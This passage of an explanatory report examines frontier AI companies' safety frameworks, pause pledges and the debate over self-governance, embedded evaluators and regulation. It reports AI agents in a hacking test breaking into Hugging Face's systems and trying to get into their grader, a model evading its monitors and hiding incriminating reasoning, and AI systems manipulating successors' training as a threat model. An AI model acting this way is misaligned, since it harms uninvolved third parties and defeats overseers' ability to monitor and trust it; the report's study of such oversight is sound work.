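# Responsibility at frontier AI companies: do safety commitments keep pace with operational risk?

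## What frontier AI companies have promised and what risks they run

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their early models mostly answered questions in a chat window. Current models can also work as AI agents, using a web browser or a code terminal to carry out many steps on their own. The skills that let an agent repair software also let it break into other companies' software. The developers themselves warn that models could help people make biological weapons or escape human control.

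Each of these companies has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Many of the rules in these policies take effect when a company releases a model, but the risks begin before release.

### Where operational risk begins

Operational risk is the chance of serious harm from how a company trains, tests, secures, uses and releases its models, and a good deal can go wrong before release.

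After a model has learned from text, its developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. The company is then running code that no person has reviewed, written by a model whose behavior is still changing. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when the company can't yet count on the model to behave as intended, it relies on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. It now holds that frontier training should take place with no live internet access.

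Testing carries a danger of its own. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of a model, testers working under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) use the strongest available settings and tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The most dangerous version of a model may therefore be one that customers never use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

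Another risk is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the owner's safeguards. Ordinary use of models inside the company also carries risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a scenario in which AI systems that do much of a developer's work have the opportunity to manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

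The nonprofit METR, which evaluates what AI models can do on their own, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing them shortly before release is therefore not enough to manage the risk. OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), likewise wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Release still adds significant risk because it gives many more people access to the model, some of them malicious, but companies need to start taking precautions before then.

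### How a safety framework works

The frameworks differ in detail but follow the same steps: choose a dangerous capability, set a threshold, test, add safeguards, decide, and publish. OpenAI's rules on hacking are a good example because its models have now gone through every step, up to the highest level.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it meets five criteria: the capability could plausibly lead to harm, the company can measure it, and the harm would be severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three capabilities qualify: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The threshold is deliberately high, so an agent could break into a company and cause real losses without coming near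 the kind of harm the framework exists to prevent.

OpenAI set two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

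The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the definition of High is vague and that its focus on automation could miss a model that makes human hackers far more effective without replacing them. It also described the Critical threshold as extremely high. The first objection seems right, and it matters because a vague threshold leaves the company free to argue about whether a model has reached it.

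Testing starts with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a risk threshold. Slower testing by human experts can follow. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later improve the same model's results. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI then began to plan as though each new model could be High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

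Six months later, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. On September 1, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra meets the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but the model might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI staff weighed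 all of this evidence together, as the framework requires, rather than relying on a single score.

OpenAI requires safeguards at each threshold. A High model needs strong security controls, protection against misuse before outsiders get access, and protection against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, the precautions must also cover development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and wrote that until it had, it would "halt further development." It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

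OpenAI halted only some of its work in August 2026. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and extended monitoring to all of the model's agentic uses. On August 18, it reported that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run. That run restarted on August 28. Whether this partial halt complied with the halt rule depends on whether the controls OpenAI wrote that month count as the missing standard.

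A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision.

Finally, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish its findings with each frontier release, though the framework lets it redact or summarize them to protect safety or intellectual property. When it released Astra on September 3, it published a system card, the customary report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, along with a summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The summary includes unflattering results. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded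 those monitors when testers instructed it to.

### From the White House to Seoul to the company frameworks

The first joint promises date from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary pledges at the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They did not name a level of danger at which they would stop.

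That idea was already circulating. The UK government, in a paper on emerging safety processes later that year, described a practice in which a developer fixes risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies adopted a version of it. The Seoul commitments have three parts:

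- On thresholds, the signatories promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to explain how they would stay below it, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy the model at all.
- On accountability, they promised to set up internal governance and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the other promises.
- On transparency, they promised to report publicly on how they were doing, except where publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

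Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) issued a progress report for that summit, covering measures such as access controls, penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into its own systems) and rewards for people who report bugs. The Seoul commitments went well beyond the White House pledges, but they let each company set its own risk thresholds and created no body to check whether it had exceeded them.

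Some signatories already had frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind, in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, notes that the frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

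The documents keep changing. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the ninth version in under three years. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February of that year, as a comprehensive rewrite. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not unconditionally promise to follow the industry-wide list if others don't. It publishes detailed safety goals and grades itself against them, but says they are not "hard commitments." OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI publicly admits the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

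OpenAI's current text is harder to identify. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European law, and stated that the older document remains the foundation. In August the company began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. No replacement appears to have been published by late November, although the company's practice had changed by then. METR's list had version 3.0 for Google DeepMind.

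### Three meanings of responsibility

People who argue about "responsible" AI companies often misunderstand each other because the word has at least three meanings. It can mean that a person has a duty to do something, has the power to do it, or must answer to someone and face consequences if it goes wrong.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group has a duty to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but it has no power to hold the model back. The framework states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster," and company leadership appoints its members. The chief executive can hold a model back and is responsible for accepting whatever risk remains. The board can overrule him, although Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, distinguishes having the legal right to intervene from actually intervening.

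OpenAI's framework does little to establish who answers for failures. The company promises to investigate reported violations and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action," but this is an employer's promise about its own staff. The framework does not specify who would hold the chief executive to account if he accepted a risk and the harm occurred. The accountability part of the Seoul commitments has a similar gap. It covers the assignment of roles and resources, and therefore duty and perhaps power, but leaves open to whom a company answers when it fails.

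### What "keeping pace" would mean

A commitment to make safeguards keep pace with capability is useful only if outsiders can check whether the company has kept it, so it needs to include dates.

One way to judge whether commitments keep pace with risk is to compare when a company set a threshold with when a model reached it. The company also needs to have decided what it will do once a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's High level for hacking passes this test fairly well, because the company had written both the definition and the required safeguards by April 2025, ten months before it released a model that it treated as High. The Critical level only half passes, because OpenAI had defined the level but not the safeguards. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but its models went from High to Critical in about seven months.

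A model rarely crosses a capability threshold at a clear moment. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, and the final decision is a judgment, so a company that waits for proof will tend to find out late. The fairer date to use is the day the company could no longer rule the capability out. For Astra, that was August 6 or 7, more than three weeks before the formal designation. A company can also avoid crossing a threshold by raising it as its models get close, so changes to the threshold are worth checking too.

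Safeguards should be in place before a model can first affect anything outside its sandbox, which may happen during a training run or a test, months before release. OpenAI has moved towards this position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is acceptably safe, which other hazardous industries already use. OpenAI calls it an aspiration and concedes that making such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard. Such safeguards also need computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much as the activity it monitors.

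Finally, a company should find and report incidents quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. The company's new target is an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something. The target therefore doesn't cover misbehavior that the system misses. After an alert, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of how well it finds and reports them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that on September 16 the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. Six disclosures could mean that its controls were failing or that it had started to look harder, and an outsider can't tell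 which from the number alone. The delays between an event, its discovery and its disclosure are more informative, if the company publishes all three dates.

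## Three views of who should answer for the risk

How much outsiders need to know about a company depends on whom it should answer to. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that developers of frontier models have a duty to handle them safely. They disagree about who should have the power to stop the work and who should hold the company to account if something goes wrong.

Some people would leave that power with the companies and let customers, investors and courts discipline them. Others would also let the companies lead, but want independent evaluators to check from the inside whether they do what they claim. A third group thinks neither arrangement will work unless a government can force a company to stop. Few people hold only one of these views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the best-known advocate of outside checks, moved considerably closer to supporting government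 regulation between September and November 2026. The Trump administration praises the companies for policing themselves but is also investigating them.

### Companies should govern themselves

In September 2026, after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied in a post that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace. He wrote that each lab can do so without waiting for the others (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

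He gave two reasons why a company would want to. People won't use an agent that ignores their instructions, so a company that neglects alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) will lose customers to one that doesn't. A company whose model causes harm may also have to pay for it. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* notes that Meta had recently faced several liability lawsuits over matters unrelated to AI.

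Zuckerberg cited Meta's own conduct as evidence. As Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Meta had held back Muse, its AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. If one company can do that in the ordinary course of business, a rival that says it can't slow down alone should explain why. Zuckerberg also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He added that other labs could make the same commitment.

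ETV Bharat also reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called safety an engineering matter rather than a legal one. He argued that people can control these systems because people build them, and that the market will punish companies that ship products they aren't sure of. On this view, the engineers who train a model learn about its flaws first and understand them best, and an official would have to get the same information from them later.

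Rules also go out of date quickly in this field. Anthropic has revised its safety policy more often than any legislature revises a statute. If Congress had made ExploitBench the official hacking test, the law would have become useless once OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the most developed case for self-governance in its analysis of the voluntary accord that the White House and leading AI companies released in late September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. Cato supports this arrangement because an auditor can find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone gets hurt, and the company can still choose an auditor without a government license. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and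 competition agency, may be able to punish a company that breaks them. If harm does occur, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from a true accident.

The administration's reasons have more to do with growth and China. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing a "very difficult calculus" between innovation and safety, with the American lead over China at stake. Bessent had pushed the administration from a purely hands-off approach towards a voluntary review of advanced models. President Trump is less worried. He praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing," according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

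Defenders of self-governance also distrust regulation. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that an industry usually ends up controlling the rules meant for it, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his argument to Amodei's proposals. Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said the public should be deeply suspicious of AI companies that request exemptions from competition law while calling for new regulation. Cato fears the government itself, and warns that vague enforcement powers would let a president punish companies he dislikes. By late June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

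Cato admits some large gaps. A new developer that never signed the accord has no obligations under it, and the text doesn't settle who decides whether a company's controls are "robust." A deeper problem is that customers and courts react to harm they can see. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which wasn't using them, and no customer could have switched to a competitor in protest beforehand. Liability also weakens when the possible damage is more than the company could pay.

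### Companies may lead, but outsiders must verify

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) begins the case for outside verification with a dilemma. Amodei holds that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a company that declines to build it deprives people of that benefit or just leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. But building it too fast is "reckless." Anthropic has tried to take a middle course by building carefully while still making money, so that other companies have a reason to compete on safety.

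Amodei calls this a "race to the top," and he explained how it works in a follow-up essay at the end of November. Thousands of people have applied to work at Anthropic, many because of some responsible practice they had heard about. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks the new recruit to describe that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, those companies "become much more interested." Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. His account also implies that a company gains little from precautions that nobody outside can confirm, because applicants can only reward practices they know about.

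Two things persuaded him by September that careful building was no longer enough. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because, he wrote, AI systems, including Anthropic's, were starting to help build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to get into the program that graded them. The break-in did little damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks every frontier company should behave as if the break-in had happened to it.

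The next premise is that extra time would be useful, which Amodei thinks was untrue until recently. When others proposed a pause in 2023, models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so there was little to study. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes another year or two of such research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean taking the time to align and safeguard each model, not halting training.

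If companies are to slow down together, each will want to know that the others have done so. Embedded evaluators would check this. They are outside assessors, such as METR, who would work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts." Amodei compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which capped Soviet and American missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data center training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators therefore probably do have to work inside the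 company.

Amodei would start with companies and bring governments in as they become able to act. Anthropic committed at once to embedded evaluators, and he asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with a waiver from competition law where they need one. Coordination with China would come in stages, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and conceivably ending with a full pause. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking walking tree. He still expects legislation to be slow, though he doesn't insist that the steps happen in strict order.

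Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Withholding capabilities would not address the risks that arise in training, testing and internal use.

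#### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes agrees with the comparison in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*. He explains that three US agencies place teams inside the commercial banks they oversee. The supervisors meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow daily operations. They judge whether the bank's leaders manage risk well, as well as checking that the paperwork is complete, and they can force the bank to fix problems they find.

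Hughes would also copy the annual stress test, in which the largest banks must show that they could survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve writes the scenarios and keeps them secret so that no bank can rehearse. An AI company would have to show that its staff could override a system or shut it down in an emergency scenario the company hadn't seen in advance.

Some evidence from banking suggests that supervision of this kind works. Michael Barr (2025) said in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, that experience shows "market discipline alone does not prevent excessive risk-taking by banks." He cited research finding that banks under closer oversight are safer than their peers and just as profitable. Barr was defending his own institution, and a correlation among banks doesn't prove much about AI companies. Still, the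 finding counts against the assumption that close supervision must make a business less competitive.

Hughes acknowledges that bank supervisors have spotted dangers and done nothing about them, that administrations have tried to reduce the work to checklists, and that examiners can come under pressure from the bank they examine. To limit that pressure, one US agency allows a lead examiner no more than five years at a single bank. Hughes would make the limit three years for AI. He also wants a new regulator to turn the requirements into binding rules, which goes well beyond what Anthropic committed to in September. Amodei's evaluators worked inside the company as bank supervisors do, but had no power to compel it to act.

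By November 30, Amodei also wanted legislation. His second essay proposes laws on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Amodei would keep existing liability and treat federal law mainly as a floor that states could build on. His timing was also political, as Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and would take control in January, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

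### Only public authority is enough

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) responded to the bank comparison. Supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it, and bankers heed them because the government can impose ruinous fines. Without that government power, he argued, embedded evaluators will resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

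Karpf's reasoning is partly about pay. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who has the same skills as the employee at the next desk and studies the same data, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluator earns as much as the employees, the money will come from people who are deeply invested in the company. Rotating examiners, the remedy used in banking, helps only if somebody other than the bank employs them.

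A company can also end a voluntary arrangement. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but expects the company's interests to prevail when they conflict with his convictions. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

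Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, but she says someone must also set measurement standards, tell the people affected when checks fail, and require repairs.

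Mackenzie Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the problem goes beyond enforcement. She begins with Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Nobody elected Altman to make that decision, even if it is the right one. A serious accident would harm many people who have never used the product and cannot refuse the risk. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Such polls show broad support for outside control, but they don't show which regulator people would trust or what they would give up for it.

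Austin applies the same test to the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. The companies have modeled it on the US securities industry's self-regulator, which she says works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, focuses on who can order a halt. He objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately because it would have made a halt order very hard to obtain. He doesn't think a few people at one company, a cabinet secretary and a judge should decide whether to "roll the dice with all our lives." Representative Ro Khanna of California wants civil and criminal liability, and complained in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) that AI executives behave like priests speaking Latin to keep everyone else from understanding.

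The strongest objection to public oversight, which Austin acknowledges, is that a government that wants speed could make matters worse. By his account, Trump threatened the frontier companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. An FTC official, explaining why the agency was investigating the industry, said that the country needed to win the race "absolutely." Wiblin sympathizes with Anthropic's reluctance to give the Trump administration wide discretion. He would leave the power to halt a model with states such as California, or at least let state attorneys general ask a court to use it. He also agrees with Amodei that laws may come too late. In the meantime, he relies on employees who object, journalists who investigate, and experts who explain in public what a company has done wrong.

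### The claim that no oversight makes the present pace acceptable

Some critics think the argument over who should supervise misses the point. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Sanders compared the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff who needs to brake, not merely slow down.

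Any system that approves models one at a time assumes that somebody can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to do this reliably. If they are right, better access and stricter auditors won't help, because the auditors will have no reliable way to test for safety. The companies would carry on as before, but "now with a stamp of approval." Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI made a narrower criticism, telling reporters that the waiting periods Amodei proposed before a powerful model may help build its successor, possibly 60 to 90 days, were too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration.

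Amodei gives three replies to calls for a pause: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The question matters because such a pause would remove the worry about rival states, leaving only the other two replies. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that AI can be built safely, or that he would notice if it couldn't.

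It is harder to judge whether other countries would join. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In the model, two players race, and the outcome depends on four quantities: the gap between the players, the advantage the winner gains, the harm from losing control of the technology, and how uncertain the players are that there is a prize. In one outcome both players pause, and in another both race. In a third, each would prefer to pause but fears that the other will cheat. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. This is a problem for Amodei, who relies heavily on export controls to keep China behind, and for Sanders, whose bill can bind only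 American companies.

### Where the three views agree

The sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. All of them want outsiders to examine frontier models. Zuckerberg calls independent evaluators "industry best practice," Cato approves of private auditors, and Karpf accepts that Amodei's proposals are potentially good ideas. All sides also want companies to face liability for harm, but they disagree about whether liability is enough. Cato relies on the FTC to punish broken promises, and Karpf thinks the agency should be far more aggressive about it.

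Cato, Wiblin and Austin all distrust a president with unlimited discretion over AI companies. Many of those who favor public authority want statutes, courts and state officials involved because they don't want to depend on whoever is president. The dispute is therefore not simply between people who trust government and people who trust business.

People who hold these views don't all agree that the danger is serious. Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax," and someone who believes that has no reason to pay for any of these arrangements.

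Evidence that every company behaved impeccably would not answer Austin's objection, because even a careful company can impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. An admirer of Zuckerberg could reply that we let carmakers and drug companies impose risks on us too. But regulators oversee those companies, and Austin is asking for roughly the same arrangement.

### The questions that divide them

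Most of the remaining disagreement depends on facts. Each view makes assumptions about how companies, evaluators and governments behave, and five questions test them.

- Do companies keep their promises when it costs them money? Self-governance depends on this more than anything else. Meta's delay of Muse is a point in its favor, but a weak one, since Meta chose the delay itself and outsiders can't easily tell what it gave up. A harder test is whether a company has sacrificed revenue or its lead to keep a promise it had made earlier. Amodei claims that Anthropic has done so many times. If promises usually give way under competition, voluntary checks will probably give way as well.

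- Did the companies' controls match the risks they were running in 2026? If the Hugging Face break-in was one company's lapse, the others may need only to avoid its mistakes. Amodei reads it as a warning about the whole industry. If controls failed even at companies that tried hard, Westover and Sheffield's position becomes more plausible.

- Can anyone inside a company say no? The White House accord relies on internal safety teams and board committees, and Wiblin relies on employees who speak up. The useful evidence would be cases in which such people delayed or stopped a model against the wishes of the chief executive, and what happened to them afterwards.

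- Can outsiders see enough, and can they publish what they see? Amodei's plan fails without this. Access to a finished model would not show how a company trained it, and a report that the company can edit may not reveal much. Who pays the evaluators, and who can dismiss them, matters here as well.

- Can law bind a frontier company quickly enough to matter? Advocates of public authority need more than a statute on the books. They need an agency or court that understands the evidence, can act before a training run is over, and will use its power for safety rather than for speed or political revenge. If no such body exists or could exist soon, voluntary checks may be the best protection available for now, even for people who think them inadequate.

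## Do companies keep safety promises that cost them money?

Frontier AI companies have given up time, and in one case a government contract, for the sake of safety or ethics, but seldom because an earlier promise required it. Companies have since rewritten the promises that would have cost the most to keep, such as Anthropic's pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

A safety promise is tested only when keeping it becomes expensive. Many promises are never tested, and others are so loose that almost any conduct would satisfy them. Judging whether a company kept its promise therefore requires the exact wording, the timing of any change, and the company's reason for the change.

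### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The pledge did not depend on what anyone else did. Under Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose the chance to study the most capable models. The company also said that determining whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved hard, and that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

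The point about measurement reflects experience that nobody had in 2023. The point about competitors is harder to accept as a new lesson, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and OpenAI was ahead of it. By 2026, the pledge had become more likely to take effect. Within months, Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, some for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic restricted access to Mythos even though it had dropped the unconditional pledge. Whether the 2023 policy would have required a pause depends on how good the company's safeguards were, which outsiders can't fully check.

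In April 2025, before it treated any model as High for hacking, OpenAI adopted a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical blog post, describes this as permission to lower the bar if a rival ships first. That is roughly right, although the clause lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards, not its capability thresholds.

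There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If attackers can already get help from a rival's model, OpenAI's restrictions may inconvenience honest users without stopping many attackers. But a second unprotected model can still add to the danger, for instance by being better at some part of the attack. And once OpenAI has loosened its safeguards, the next company can cite that to justify loosening its own. The requirement that OpenAI remain more protective than the rival slows this process but does not stop it. OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, and it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

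OpenAI had also promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out the necessary safeguards. When that promise applied to Astra in August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of the work for a few weeks. The promise clearly affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI itself decided when the pause had lasted long enough.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached a danger line. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed having the option of a wider slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. Their support was conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on terms that others could verify. None of the proposals defined what would trigger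 the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The promise should have been easy to check because it included a number and a deadline.

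The commitment quickly became costly, because the chips the team used couldn't be used to train or run products. In May 2024, Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned over safety concerns, and OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received the promised resources. OpenAI replied that it had made the commitment to AI safety work in general, not to that team.

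The original announcement gives some support to both sides. OpenAI introduced the team and the computing pledge together, so most readers connected them, but it also said it expected other teams to contribute. On OpenAI's reading, the promise is almost impossible to break, because alignment research would count towards the total, and so might monitoring its own agents, which the company has to do anyway. OpenAI hasn't published an account of the spending that would let an outsider decide.

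The pledge also shrinks relative to OpenAI's total computing power as the company grows, because it covers a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023. If that total had since grown tenfold, the full pledge would be 2% of it. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has time to meet it. A promise of a fixed share of each year's computing power, with a published breakdown, would have avoided most of this argument.

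### Faster tests and late reports in 2025

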